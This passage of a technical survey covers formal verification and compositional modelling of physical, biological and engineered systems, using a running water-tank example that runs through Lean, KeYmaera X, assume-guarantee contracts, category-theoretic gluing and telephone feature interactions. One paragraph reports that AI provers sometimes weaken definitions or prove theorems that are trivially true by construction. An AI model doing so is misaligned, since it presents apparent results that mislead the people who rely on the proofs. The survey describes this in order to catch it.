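A proof about real numbers also doesn't cover a program, because computers round numbers. Rocq has been used on this problem the longest. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes LAProof, a Rocq library that bounds the rounding error in matrix calculations and connects one of them to C code. It also describes a verified program that simulates waves. Lean's tools are newer. *FloatLib* (2026) provides computer arithmetic with proved error bounds, and the NLA-lib library covers numerical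 linear algebra. To use mathlib's probability and Rocq's verified C code in one project, a modeller would have to translate one of them.

### A definition in Lean, line by line

Yin and Kudryashov define a solution of a differential equation in a couple of lines. The same pattern, applied to the tank's equation dV/dt = p − d, gives:

```
def IsTankHistory
    (V p d : ℝ → ℝ)
    (I : Set ℝ) : Prop :=
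  ∀ t ∈ I, HasDerivWithinAt V (p t - d t) I t
```

- `def IsTankHistory` names the definition.
- `(V p d : ℝ → ℝ)` introduces three functions that give a real number for every moment: the volume, the inflow and the draw.
- `(I : Set ℝ) : Prop :=` introduces a set of moments, for example one day. `Prop` declares that the definition produces a statement, which may be true or false.
- `∀ t ∈ I, ...` is that statement. At every moment t in I, the volume V has slope p − d. `HasDerivWithinAt` comes from mathlib, and "within" means that at the start and end of the day only the slope on the inside counts.

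Lean accepts this definition, but it has several faults. The numbers have no units, and nothing keeps the volume between 0 and 100. The most serious fault is that on some days no volume V can satisfy the definition. If the draw is constant and the pump starts at noon, the required slope jumps by 10 at that moment, but a function with a slope at every moment cannot have a slope that jumps. Because no tank history satisfies the definition on that day, Lean would accept a proof that every such history stays above zero, and also a proof that every one runs dry.

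The author can fix this by requiring V to be continuous and using its slope just after each moment, which means replacing the last `I` with `Set.Ici t`, mathlib's name for all times from t onwards. The change is small, but somebody has to notice that it is needed. A simple test would be to prove that at least one history exists in which the pump switches on.

### Physics

The main shared library for physics is Physlib, formed by merging two Lean projects, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. It contains basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Krippendorf and colleagues, one of whom started Physlib and helps maintain it, explain that it has no single set of fundamental laws. A contributor may start from any model and state its assumptions as conditions in the theorems. They discourage contributors from declaring physical laws as axioms, because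 two incompatible axioms would undermine every later proof.

This work has already found errors. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a model with two kinds of Higgs field, and formalising it in Lean showed that the condition misses edge cases. In quantum information theory, a team used formalisation to check a corrected proof of a theorem after others had found a gap in the original.

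Physlib's contents reflect the interests of theoretical physicists. The survey by Krippendorf and colleagues also covers optical systems, thermodynamics and special relativity, but it mentions nothing like the engineering handbooks that Omohundro wants to formalise. Support for units is also at an early stage. *Lean4Physics* (2025) builds them into a separate library, also called PhysLib.

### Machines and infrastructure

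A tank with a pump is a hybrid system, which means that its volume changes continuously while its switch changes in jumps. Specialised provers avoid the trouble at noon by treating the two kinds of change separately. The best known, KeYmaera X, describes a system as a small program. A simplified tank, in which an operator reads the gauge at least every half hour, would look like this:

1. `d := *` gives the demand any value at all, and the test `?(4 ≤ d ≤ 8)` then discards values outside the range.
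2. If V is 20 or less, the operator sets p to 10. If V is 90 or more, the operator sets p to 0. Otherwise p stays as it is.
3. V changes continuously according to V′ = p − d, for at most half an hour.
4. The star in `(...)*` repeats these steps any number of times.

The specification is a formula that requires 0 < V < 100 after every possible run. To prove it, the user needs an invariant, a property that every round preserves. Here the invariant is that V lies between 16 and 93 and the pump is either fully on or off. The starting volume, between 20 and 90, satisfies it. A round that starts just above 20 with the pump off can lose at most 4 m³, and one that starts just below 90 with the pump on can gain at most 3 m³. Below 20 the pump is on and the volume rises, and above 90 it is off and the volume falls, so every round preserves the invariant. This version takes a shortcut by letting demand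 change only when the operator reads the gauge. The limits would be the same without the shortcut, but the prover would not have detected it.

Provers in this family have handled much larger systems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) cites a 2011 proof about adaptive cruise control by Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor, which shows that any number of cars on a road can avoid collisions if each follows the verified control rules, even when new cars join. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a vehicle controller from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, as a loop of control steps and continuous motion. It combines proof about this model with monitoring of the running system.

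KeYmaera X relies on outside software such as Mathematica for some of its reasoning, so Doll and Shames want Lean's kernel to check everything. Their library contains theorems about Lyapunov functions, the certificates that Ammann hopes AI systems will search for. One version of these theorems covers continuous, discrete and hybrid systems together.

Affeldt and colleagues verified a tilt estimator, which a humanoid robot uses to work out which way is up from its motion sensors. They proved the first half of the original theorem, that the estimate always settles on either the true direction or its exact opposite. The proof leaves open the second half, that almost every starting point leads to the true direction, which is what a robot's designers need. The model also treats the sensors' readings as exact, and Affeldt and colleagues list calibration and the correctness of the computer program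 as separate matters.

### Biology

Reaction networks, which SBML files describe, are the best-developed part of formal biology. The usual assumption, called mass action, is that each reaction's rate is proportional to the product of its reactants' concentrations.

*Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026) proves in Lean that these networks always settle towards equilibrium if they can reach a state in which every reaction runs exactly as fast as its reverse. The theorem holds for any positive rate constants. It doesn't apply to most processes in a living cell, because the cell uses energy to stay away from such a state.

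*Ripple* (2026) presents a formalisation, produced by AI systems, of the theory of computing with reaction networks. Its most useful part for a library of world models may be Kurtz's theorem, which explains when the combined effect of random collisions between many molecules is closely approximated by smooth differential equations. A modeller could use the theorem to justify replacing a detailed random model with these simpler equations.

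*Population-Induced Phase Transitions and the Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2019) studies a small reaction network whose behaviour changes when the number of molecules passes a threshold. Below 2³⁵ molecules (about 34 billion), the network always finishes with a majority of the "blue" kind. Simulations with a few thousand molecules would never reveal the threshold, but an Isabelle proof covers every starting population.

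*Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE* formalises the SIR model, the standard textbook model of an epidemic, in Isabelle. The model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The proofs show that the size of each group never becomes negative, that the total population stays constant and that a solution exists for all future time.

The curated models in BioModels, by contrast, describe particular cells and diseases with numerical values but have no theorems attached. In principle, someone could load one into Lean and prove things about it. But many biological models use rate laws other than mass action, so the existing theorems would cover only some of them.

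### Human behaviour

Formal models of people mostly consist of limits on what people do. The tank's demand component is one example, and driving is another. Suppose a self-driving car follows a car with a human driver, both travelling at 30 metres per second. In the model, the human driver can do anything with the pedals except brake harder than 8 m/s². The rear car starts braking at 6 m/s² within half a second of the front car braking, and doesn't speed up before then. The front car needs at least 56 metres to stop. The rear car travels at most 15 metres before it brakes and 75 more while braking, so a gap of 34 metres is always enough to prevent a collision. The proof uses no psychology and holds for every driver within the braking limit. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed safety rules of this kind in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

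The braking limit of 8 m/s² is a claim about tyres, roads and people, and it fails if the front car hits a wall. Limits become less useful as people gain more choices. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but nothing similar limits what a voter believes or whether a patient stops taking a drug. A model that allows everything a person might do is sound, but a proof of safety may be impossible because some of that behaviour causes harm.

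A second approach describes people by rules. The tank's operator, for example, follows written instructions, each with a deadline. Such rules are easy to formalise when an organisation has already written them down, as it usually has for pilots and control-room staff. Validation is still needed to check whether staff follow them in difficult conditions. Economists often model people as agents who maximise a payoff, and these agents are precise because the theory defines them that way. Krippendorf and colleagues mention EconCSLib, a Lean library for research in economics and computation.

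No proof assistant has a shared collection of empirical models of human behaviour comparable to Physlib. Krippendorf and colleagues doubt that every field should want one. They give the example of history, where events have many causes that are hard to model, and argue that formalisation there could do harm by giving an unwarranted impression of reliability. The same concern applies to predictions of how a crowd will react to a rumour.

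### From a theorem to a measured model

Most of the works above formalise the mathematics of a theory, but a usable model also needs constants, a starting state and a domain of validity. In the SIR model, suppose recovery takes ten days on average and almost everyone is susceptible at first. If each infected person initially infects 0.3 people a day, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak. If the rate is 0.2, about 15% is. The Isabelle theorems are true in both cases, so a hospital planning its beds can't use them to find out which case it faces. The infection rate also changes when people start to stay at home, so even a good measurement of it has a limited domain of validity.

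Formal mathematics can help to keep track of measurement errors. Mathlib includes Grönwall's inequality, which Yin and Kudryashov use to show that solutions are unique. Suppose a real system and its model start at most δ apart, and the model's rates are wrong by at most ε. After a time t, the two are at most

δe^(Kt) + (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1)

apart, where K measures how strongly the rates respond to the state. When K is zero the bound is δ + εt. The tank is such a case, because neither the pump nor the households respond to small differences in volume while the switch stays put. If the gauge is off by 1 m³ and the net flow by 0.5 m³ an hour, the prediction is off by at most 13 m³ after a day. With K at 0.2 a day, roughly as in the faster epidemic, a starting error of ten cases could grow to about 4,000 in a month. The theorem also tolerates a pump that switches, since it needs only the slope just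 after each moment. But δ and ε have to come from measurements, and no library described here contains them.

Krippendorf and colleagues expect formal methods to benefit fields with long or disputed derivations first. Formulas fitted to data, which much of engineering depends on, look less suitable, but the group suggests that formalisation could still make people state the range and error of each fit, which physicists often leave out. A library of pump models would consist largely of fitted formulas, so requiring these details may be the most useful thing a proof assistant could do for it.

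### What AI provers changed

Until recently, a step that takes one line on paper could take a day to write in Lean. Krippendorf and colleagues say the field has changed dramatically since mid-2025, and that the strongest provers now tend to be general-purpose AI models or agents built on them. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which builds partly on a long-running project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. In physics, coding assistants helped a team of experts construct a simple quantum field in four dimensions and prove that it has the required properties. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to the kind of system that KeYmaera X handles.

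The libraries themselves have grown more slowly. In July 2026 mathlib had 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). By 24 September both figures had risen by about 2.5%. Growth is slower partly because people review what goes in. Physlib has opened a separate area called PhyslibAlpha with lighter review, and a new library, Tau Ceti, accepts mathematics written mainly by AI agents.

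Krippendorf and colleagues find AI weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. Whether a proof compiles gives an AI system a reliable signal, but a bad definition usually compiles too. Language models sometimes define a narrower object than the one intended, or add assumptions that make the proof easier. They also produce theorems with impressive names that are true only because the definition already contains the conclusion. For example, an author could define a tank's "safe volume" as one between 0 and 100 and then prove that every safe volume is below 100.

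AI can also help catch such mistakes. Many physics projects accept a definition only after its author has proved facts that should hold if the definition is right, such as special cases, symmetries and limits. AI systems are good at writing these tests. A test for a history with a working pump would have exposed the fault in the Lean definition above.

The amount that people have to read may matter more than the length of the proofs. The Lean development behind *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* has about 9,300 lines, of which some 7,900 are adapted from a formalisation by OpenAI. To know what it proves, a reader has to check fewer than sixty lines of definitions and statement beyond mathlib. Mathematical claims are often short even when their proofs are very long. A world model of a power station, however, would consist mostly of definitions, one for every valve,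 breaker and operator. A kernel can't check whether those definitions are right, and writing them is what AI systems do least reliably.

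## What composition theory guarantees

A model of a power station would contain hundreds of components that somebody would have to join. In 2024 Dalrymple listed as an open problem whether proofs about components can be combined into a proof about the whole system. Engineers have joined models with standard connectors for decades, computer scientists use contracts, and category theorists have developed a general mathematical theory of composition. Each method gives a different assurance about the combined model.

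### Modelica and FMI

Engineers have used Modelica since the late 1990s to model cars, power plants and buildings. Its components meet at connectors, which carry pairs of variables. Each pair has a potential, such as pressure or voltage, and a flow, such as water or electric current. When a modeller links several connectors, the software adds equations that make the potentials at the joint equal and the flows into the components sum to zero.

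Suppose the water tank's outlet branches to two villages, which draw 5 and 3 m³ an hour. The flows at the joint must sum to zero. The flows into the villages are +5 and +3, so the flow into the tank's outlet is −8, and the tank loses 8 m³ an hour. Nobody has to write that equation by hand, and no water can appear or vanish at the joint.

Influence through a connector runs both ways. If the pump and the tank share a pressure, a fuller tank pushes back on the pump and slows it. The four-component model of the tank ignores this effect. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, points out that in nature, if one system can affect another, the second can generally also affect the first. One-way influence, with fixed inputs and outputs, is an approximation that suits engineered systems better than natural ones.

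Since 2007 Modelica has also required each component to supply its share of the equations, so that an assembly has as many equations as unknowns. The assembly can still have no solution. For example, connecting an ideal pump that always delivers 10 m³ an hour to an ideal valve that always passes exactly 8 gives four equations in four unknowns (a pressure and a flow on each side), but no solution, because the two flows must be equal. Each component is a reasonable model in other systems.

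FMI joins finished programs instead of equations. Each component is a zip file containing compiled code and a list of its variables. The importing software calls standard functions to set the inputs, run the component for a short time and read the outputs. Suppliers can therefore share a simulator without revealing its equations, which is much of FMI's appeal in the car industry, but users then can't prove anything about those equations.

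In co-simulation, each program runs on its own between exchanges of data. If the tank and the operator exchange values once an hour, the operator's program may detect almost an hour late that the volume has fallen below 20 m³, and up to 8 m³ can drain in the meantime. The result then depends on the interval between exchanges, which is not part of either model. FMI guarantees that the programs can exchange numbers, but the user has to check whether the combined simulation is accurate.

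### The assume-guarantee rule

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed assume-guarantee reasoning in 1985 as a way to check large systems one part at a time. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general version. Take a component with state s and input i, whose next state is u(s, i) and whose output is v(s). Its author chooses three conditions: φ describes the safe states, α is the assumption about inputs, and γ is the guarantee about outputs. The component meets this contract if

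φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

The first line means that a safe state and an acceptable input always lead to another safe state. The second means that the output meets its guarantee whenever the state is safe.

Joining n components requires two more checks, this time on the wiring. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption α about whatever lies outside the whole, must imply every component's own assumption. The guarantees must also imply the guarantee γ that the whole offers:

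γ₁ and … and γₙ and α ⇒ α₁ and … and αₙ

γ₁ and … and γₙ ⇒ γ

If these hold and every component starts in a safe state, the whole stays safe, and nobody has to look inside the components again.

Two components can rely on each other without making the argument circular, because the rule moves forward in time. An output depends only on the present state, so if all the states are safe now, all the guarantees hold now. The inputs are then acceptable, which makes the next states safe.

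Capucci and Myers also give a rule that carries contracts from simple models to detailed ones. If a map sends each detailed state to a simple one and respects the dynamics, then whenever the simple model meets a contract, the detailed model meets the matching one. This rule is related to the sound abstraction described earlier.

### Contracts for the water tank

For the water tank, the contracts could look like this, with V in m³ and p and d in m³ an hour:

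| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | nothing | d is between 4 and 8 |
| Pump | nothing | p is 10 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off |
| Operator | V starts between 20 and 90, falls by at most 8 an hour and rises by at most 6 | the switch is on whenever V is 16 or less, and off whenever V is 93 or more |
| Tank | p is between 0 and 10, and d between 4 and 8; p is at least 8 when V is 16 or less, and at most 4 when V is 93 or more | V falls by at most 8 an hour, rises by at most 6, and stays between 16 and 93 |

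The pump and the households meet their guarantees by definition. The operator's guarantee rests on the same arithmetic as the KeYmaera X proof. In the half hour the operator may take to act, V can fall at most 4 m³ below 20 or rise at most 3 m³ above 90.

The tank's net flow p − d always lies between −8 and 6, which gives the two limits on how fast V can change. When V is 16 or less, at least 8 m³ an hour comes in and at most 8 goes out, so V can't fall. When V is 93 or more, at most 4 comes in and at least 4 goes out, so V can't rise. V starts between 20 and 90, so it stays between 16 and 93.

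The wiring check compares the second column with the third. The operator assumes the speed limits that the tank guarantees, which depend only on the pump and the households. The tank assumes enough inflow when it is low, which the operator and the pump provide together. The composed system therefore keeps V between 16 and 93 m³, well inside the specification of 0 to 100. The range can't be narrower, because a steady draw of 8 and the slowest permitted operator bring the tank down to 16. Unlike the simplified KeYmaera X program, this argument lets demand change at any moment.

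If a new version of a component meets the old contract, the other proofs still hold. Contracts can also leave room for wear. The tank's contract needs an inflow of 8, not 10, so a worn pump that delivers 8.5 would still do. But some changes affect connected components. If new houses raise the maximum draw to 9, the tank can lose 9 m³ an hour. The operator can then let the tank fall to 15.5, and someone has to work through three of the four contracts again.

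### Gluing models along a shared boundary

Category theorists start from the idea of an open system, which is a model with some of its variables marked as its boundary. They write one as

X → S ← Y

where S is the model, X and Y are lists of names, and the arrows show which variable in S each name refers to. This shape is called a cospan. In a structured cospan, S has more structure than the lists. S might be a network of reactions, for example, while X and Y are just names. To join X → S ← Y to Y → T ← Z, one glues S and T together wherever a name in Y points to a variable in each. The two variables become one, and if the models are differential equations, the software adds up their rates of change.

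AlgebraicJulia, a family of open-source packages in the programming language Julia, does this automatically. Baez, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, used it to assemble a COVID-19 model from three parts. In the model's stock and flow diagrams, boxes called stocks represent numbers of people, and arrows called flows represent people moving between stocks.

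1. The transmission part moves susceptible people through exposure and infection to recovery, some of them by way of hospital.
2. The vaccination part has stocks for partly and fully vaccinated people. It moves susceptible people into the first stock, and returns some of them as their protection wanes.
3. The third part follows infected people who never show symptoms.

The transmission and vaccination parts both contain a stock S of susceptible people. After gluing, its equation is

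dS/dt = (−βSI/N + R/t_w) + (−r_v S + V_P/t_w)

The first bracket comes from the transmission part, in which susceptible people catch the disease at a rate that depends on the number infected, I, out of a population of N, and recovered people, R, lose their immunity after an average time t_w. The second bracket comes from the vaccination part, in which susceptible people get a first dose at the rate r_v and partly vaccinated people, V_P, lose their protection. An epidemiologist can rewrite the vaccination part without changing the other two, and the software works out the new equations.

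Gluing can go wrong if two stocks have the same name but different meanings. Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022), in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, guard against this by giving every stock a type. In a model of malaria, the software can then reject an attempt to glue a group of people to a group of mosquitoes, or an event that turns one into the other.

### What the categorical theorems prove

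The main theorems have a common form. Write F for the procedure that turns a diagram into equations and ∘ for gluing. Then

F(A ∘ B) = F(A) ∘ F(B)

Modellers get the same equations whether they glue two diagrams and derive the equations of the result, or derive the equations of each diagram and glue those. Libkind and colleagues point out that the order in which modellers join three or more parts doesn't matter either. So the equations of the whole depend only on the equations of the parts and how the parts are wired together.

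Baez proves a similar theorem for black-boxing, which keeps only the values and flows that are possible at a model's boundary in a steady state, when nothing inside is changing. One can find the steady states of two joined models by combining the steady states of each, as long as the flow out of one equals the flow into the other. A team could use this result with a black-boxed component without seeing its equations.

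The structure of the diagram guarantees that some properties carry over to the glued model. If every event in each part leaves the number of people unchanged, every event in the glued model does too, so the total population stays constant. Libkind and colleagues derive this from their types, without simulation.

But the theorems don't establish that the whole is safe, stable or accurate. For the water tank, they would guarantee that the four components combine into the right equations, but showing that the volume never falls below 16 m³ would still require the contracts. "Meaning" here refers to equations, and Libkind and colleagues note that interpreting their models as real-world phenomena is outside the scope of their work. When they fitted a glued model to five months of COVID-19 data from the US state of Georgia, the estimated initial population was off by a factor of about ten. The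 gluing was correct, but the model didn't suit the data. The theorems would also hold if two parts contained the same flow and the software counted it twice, as can happen with a protein when BioModels entries are merged.

### How stable parts can form an unstable whole

Take two pressure-control stations on a water network. Let x be how far a station's pressure is from normal and u the deviation at its neighbour, and suppose that

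dx/dt = −x + g·u

with time in hours. The number g, called the gain, measures how strongly a station reacts to its neighbour. Alone, each station returns to normal. If the neighbour's deviation is limited, the station's own deviation eventually settles to at most g times that limit. Control engineers call this input-to-state stability, and it holds here for every positive g.

When the stations are connected in a loop, each reacts to the other. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the deviations changes at a rate of g − 1 times its own size, so it shrinks when g = 0.5 and grows when g = 2. If g = 2 and both stations start one unit above normal, each is about 20 units above normal after three hours. With g = 2, the combined system is unstable even though each station passes its own stability test and the wiring gives the right equations.

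Capucci and Myers give conditions under which stability survives. Their method uses a Lyapunov function, which for an isolated system never increases. A component with inputs needs a weaker rule: the function may grow with the input, but must otherwise shrink. For a station, the function φ = x² works, because

dφ/dt = −2x² + 2gxu ≤ −φ + g²u²

The term −φ is the station's tendency to recover, and g²u² is the most that its neighbour can add. In the loop, the neighbour's u² is simply the other station's φ. Adding the two inequalities gives, for the total Φ,

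dΦ/dt ≤ −(1 − g²)Φ

Each station starts with a recovery rate of 1, and the connection uses up g² of it. Capucci and Myers call the amount used the slack, and they require that enough recovery be left over. The loop passes with g = 0.5, which uses 0.25, but fails with g = 2, which uses 4. They also require that the assumption about the whole's outside inputs not depend on the whole's own outputs. The pair meets this requirement because it has no outside inputs.

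The trouble comes from the loop. Eduardo Sontag, who introduced this notion of stability, had shown earlier that stability always carries over if the first station affects the second and the second doesn't affect the first. For loops, control engineers have long used the small-gain condition, which requires the gains around the loop to multiply to less than 1. Capucci and Myers add a form of the argument that covers many wirings at once and treats stability certificates as a kind of contract.

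This check can also reject a stable pair. Suppose the second station reacts with a gain of −2, so that it pushes against the first one's deviation instead of amplifying it. The pair then oscillates back to normal. But the calculation above contains only the square of each gain, so it can't distinguish −2 from 2, and the loop fails the check. Analyzing both stations together would show that Φ always shrinks. Contracts save work by leaving out details such as the sign of a gain, but a proof sometimes needs those details.

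### CatColab and double categories

The most accessible tool based on this mathematics is CatColab, a free web application from the Topos Institute, an applied category theory research organisation. Users write models in online notebooks, using one of several modelling languages that the software calls logics. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), released in June, users can now join models by shared variables in all of these logics. For example, a user can build a food chain from two copies of a small predator-prey model, one linking rabbits to grass and the other linking foxes to rabbits, by making the rabbit population a shared variable. Users can search for existing models to import, and the software draws a diagram of how the parts connect.

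Users can also write, join and simulate their own systems of differential equations, provided that the terms are polynomials. The import of models from Petrinaut is experimental, and a link to AlgebraicJulia so far supports only a demonstration. The Topos Institute plans to use that link for agent-based models and partial differential equations. In a July talk, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, Cuffaro (2026) presented a strategy for connecting CatColab to Decapodes, a package for partial differential equations. The talk's stated aims included a demonstration. The June release notes list no contracts or stability certificates, so a user can assemble the tank in CatColab but would have to prove its safety elsewhere.

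The theory behind ARIA's plans is more ambitious. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds Capucci and Myers, who build on Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers's *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025). This theory uses double categories, which have two ways of combining things instead of the usual one. The first joins systems to each other, and the second relates a system to a different version of itself, such as a simpler one.

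In Baez and colleagues' example of the second direction, a model with separate stocks for recovered and dead people maps to a simpler one with a single stock of "removed" people, whose removal rate must be the sum of the recovery and death rates. In a double category, simplifying two parts and then joining them agrees with joining them and then simplifying the whole. Users of a library could therefore replace a detailed pump model with a coarse one inside a larger model and know how the original larger model relates to the new one.

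Libkind and Myers's general theory covers composing models both by sharing variables, as in Modelica and AlgebraicJulia, and by passing outputs to inputs, as in FMI. Software has lagged behind the theory. Baez wrote in September 2025 that CatColab uses double categories for a different purpose, and that ARIA's programme "may develop software" from Libkind and Myers's work. In April 2026, Capucci and Myers still left practical tools for checking models to future work.

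### Who uses these tools, and whether they need the mathematics

Modelica and FMI have large industrial user bases. There is much less evidence that modellers use the categorical tools, and it comes mostly from people who helped build them. The best example is in Canada, where computational epidemiologists Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li helped run the country's COVID-19 modelling. They told the tools' developers that public health modellers use stock and flow diagrams more than Petri nets, then worked with them on StockFlow, the package behind the glued COVID-19 model. Osgood's student Eric Redekopp added a web interface.

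That model simplifies one that Saskatchewan used for daily reporting and Canada's public health agency used for weekly reports. Among other things, it leaves out deaths and transmission by people without symptoms. Another team used AlgebraicJulia to recreate part of the UK's main COVID-19 model. Both projects show that the tools can express models that governments have relied on, but not that any government chose the tools for its own work. In 2022, Baez and colleagues called producing useful software that its intended users embrace "one of the main challenges of applied category theory". They said they would train more modellers once the web interface was good enough.

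*AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl* (Patterson, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), the record for the package at the centre of AlgebraicJulia, lists contributors from several universities and a company. Contributing code does not mean that they have used the package to model a disease.

Critics can fairly object that the mathematics adds little to what engineers already do. Modelica users were gluing variables together long before anyone wrote about structured cospans, and control engineers already had the small-gain condition. Baez concedes part of the point. After using the theory to join rocks with springs, he says that three rocks and two springs don't require such an elaborate formalism. He had also thought the theory might help chemists prove new theorems about reactions, but theorems about the dynamics of open Petri nets with rates have, in his words, "not happened yet", partly because few people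 have tried.

He replies that the formalism makes explicit what a physicist does intuitively when combining two sets of equations. That should help people who want to prove things about combined systems or automate building them. Baez and colleagues add that the existing software for stock and flow diagrams had no proper way to join two models, so modellers passed data files between models or built a third model by hand that contained both.

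The theory also lets modellers combine parts of different kinds. Libkind and colleagues describe a malaria model that uses ordinary differential equations for infection in people and mosquitoes, and a delay equation for mosquito bites, because a mosquito takes time to become infectious. The software turns the ordinary equations into delay equations with no delay, then joins all three parts. The theorem about translation and gluing justifies this step.

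This reply is weak for a team that works on one epidemic with one set of tools, but stronger for a library whose components come from many fields. Someone who joins three rocks with two springs can check the result by eye, but nobody will check every connection when software joins hundreds of components from different authors. The rule for joining them therefore has to be right in general.

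## How correct components fail together

Software can join hundreds of components by a generally correct rule and still produce a system that misbehaves. Each component meets its specification alone, but the combination violates at least one of those specifications. Telephone engineers call this the feature interaction problem. A feature is an addition to the basic telephone service, such as call forwarding, and engineers usually develop and test each one separately. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, explains that features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches, and that their interactions became a notorious source of bugs, delays and extra cost.

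### Two telephone features and one call

Suppose Bob subscribes to call waiting and to call forwarding when busy. He is talking to Alice when Carol rings. Call waiting should play a tone so that Bob can switch to Carol, while call forwarding should send Carol to another number. The network can't do both, so one of Bob's services won't work as it should. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) use this example to introduce the problem in *Feature interaction*.

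The definition can be written as a formula. Let N be the basic telephone service, F₁ and F₂ two features, and P₁ and P₂ their requirements. The sign ⊕ means "combined with" and ⊨ means "meets". The features interact if

N ⊕ F₁ ⊨ P₁ and N ⊕ F₂ ⊨ P₂, but N ⊕ F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ P₁ and P₂

Some conflicts involve features that belong to different people. Suppose Alice has barred calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, either she reaches a number she has barred or Bob's forwarding fails. Neither customer could have found the conflict by looking only at their own subscriptions.

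Calder and colleagues call adding a feature non-monotonic, meaning it can make a true statement about the system false. A library like mathlib doesn't have this problem, because a new theorem never falsifies an old one. A theorem about an assembly also stays true when someone adds a component, but it describes the old assembly, not the one now in use.

### What the detection contests found

In 1998 Nancy Griffeth and colleagues organised a contest for tools that detect conflicts between features. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), six entrants analysed ten features over five months, then two more in about two weeks.

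du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, reports on the entry that won the award for best tool. It simulated four telephone users who dialled, answered and hung up at random, and compared the results with requirements that her team had written for each feature. The team ran about a million test cases on each of 78 combinations. The tool reported 83 interactions, of which about three-quarters were valid by the contest committee's list, and missed 19 others on that list.

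It missed them because the team had never written down the relevant requirements. Nobody had thought to state that hanging up ends a call, because it normally does, but with call waiting it may not.

The team also tried a model checker on twelve pairs of features. It found six of the twelve interactions that testing had found in those pairs. The other six were in four pairs that were too large to check with 128 MB of memory, though more memory would have let the checker get further. Because the team described the users too narrowly, the checker also proved one requirement that was false.

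Features cause less trouble when experienced designers combine ones they already know. *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* (Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes, 2005) describes a study of nine features supplied by Mitel, a maker of telephone systems. The researchers' program compared the features' requirements and flagged 43 possible conflicts. In 21 of these, two features reacted differently to the same event, and in 22 one feature triggered another. The researchers then tested detailed designs of six of the features and found no real conflicts, because Mitel's designers had already dealt with them. A user may be the first person to combine particular components from a public library, so nobody will have dealt with their conflicts beforehand.

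Calder and colleagues found that a decade of research had produced no clear solution. Most trials used only a few features and known conflicts, and companies rarely disclosed their methods. The reviewers thought formal methods had mainly improved understanding of the problem.

### Cars and homes

Calder and colleagues also describe a car that unlocks its doors after a crash so that passengers can get out. A thief can get in by hitting the front of the parked car. The lock and the crash response both work as designed, but the designers of the crash response assumed that somebody would be inside.

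Such a conflict could appear between driving features. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, a gap of 34 metres was enough if the rear car began braking at 6 m/s² within half a second. Suppose the rear car's maker adds a feature that limits braking to 4 m/s² when a third car is close behind, to avoid being hit from behind. The rear car then travels up to 15 metres before braking and 112.5 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 72 metres and can hit the car in front if the gap is only 34.

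Household appliances can interfere with each other even when their programs aren't connected. Suppose one service opens a bedroom window when the air is stale, and another runs a 2 kW heater when the room falls below 18 °C. On a cold night, the heater could run for eight hours and use 16 kWh without warming the room. Checking the software connections would not reveal the conflict, because the programs exchange no data. A world model could reveal it, but only if the model included the air in the room.

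### A tariff saver for the water tank

Suppose the electricity supplier offers the water company a device that blocks the pump during the three hours a day when power is most expensive. The device meets its specification that the pump use no electricity in those hours. If the tank holds 20 m³ when the block begins and households draw 8 m³ an hour, the tank is empty after 2.5 hours and the households have no water for the last half hour.

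A trial could easily miss this fault. If households draw 6 m³ an hour, the tank still holds 2 m³ at the end of the peak. Even at 8 m³ an hour, it runs dry only if it starts the peak with 24 m³ or less. Under a steady draw of 8 m³ an hour, the tank is at or below that level roughly 6 to 11% of the time, depending on how quickly the operator reacts. If each peak began at a random point in the tank's cycle, a ten-day trial at maximum demand would miss the fault about a third to just over half of the time.

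There is enough water to satisfy both specifications. With the pump running, the tank gains at least 2 m³ an hour, or 42 m³ in the 21 hours between peaks, and a peak uses at most 24 m³. A device that made sure the tank held more than 24 m³ before each peak would save the same money safely. But its designers would have to know about the tank, and the electricity supplier may have designed the device to work with any pump.

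### Four causes

Two features may need the **same resource**. Zave describes a traveller who uses a credit-card calling feature to reach his voicemail. He presses # as a voicemail command, but the calling feature treats it as an instruction to end the call. Similarly, the operator and the tariff saver control the same pump.

Contradictory goals are harder to remove with better engineering. If Alice doesn't want her phone to reach Carol and Bob wants his calls to reach Carol, they can't both get what they want.

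**Unstated assumptions** often go unnoticed until another feature breaks them, as with the inertial unit on Ariane 5. In one of Zave's examples, Bob emails Alice through a service that hides his address. He then sets up an automatic reply for his holiday, and Alice's next message triggers a reply from his real address, which reveals who he is. The pump's contract in the previous section also lists no assumptions, although the pump needs power.

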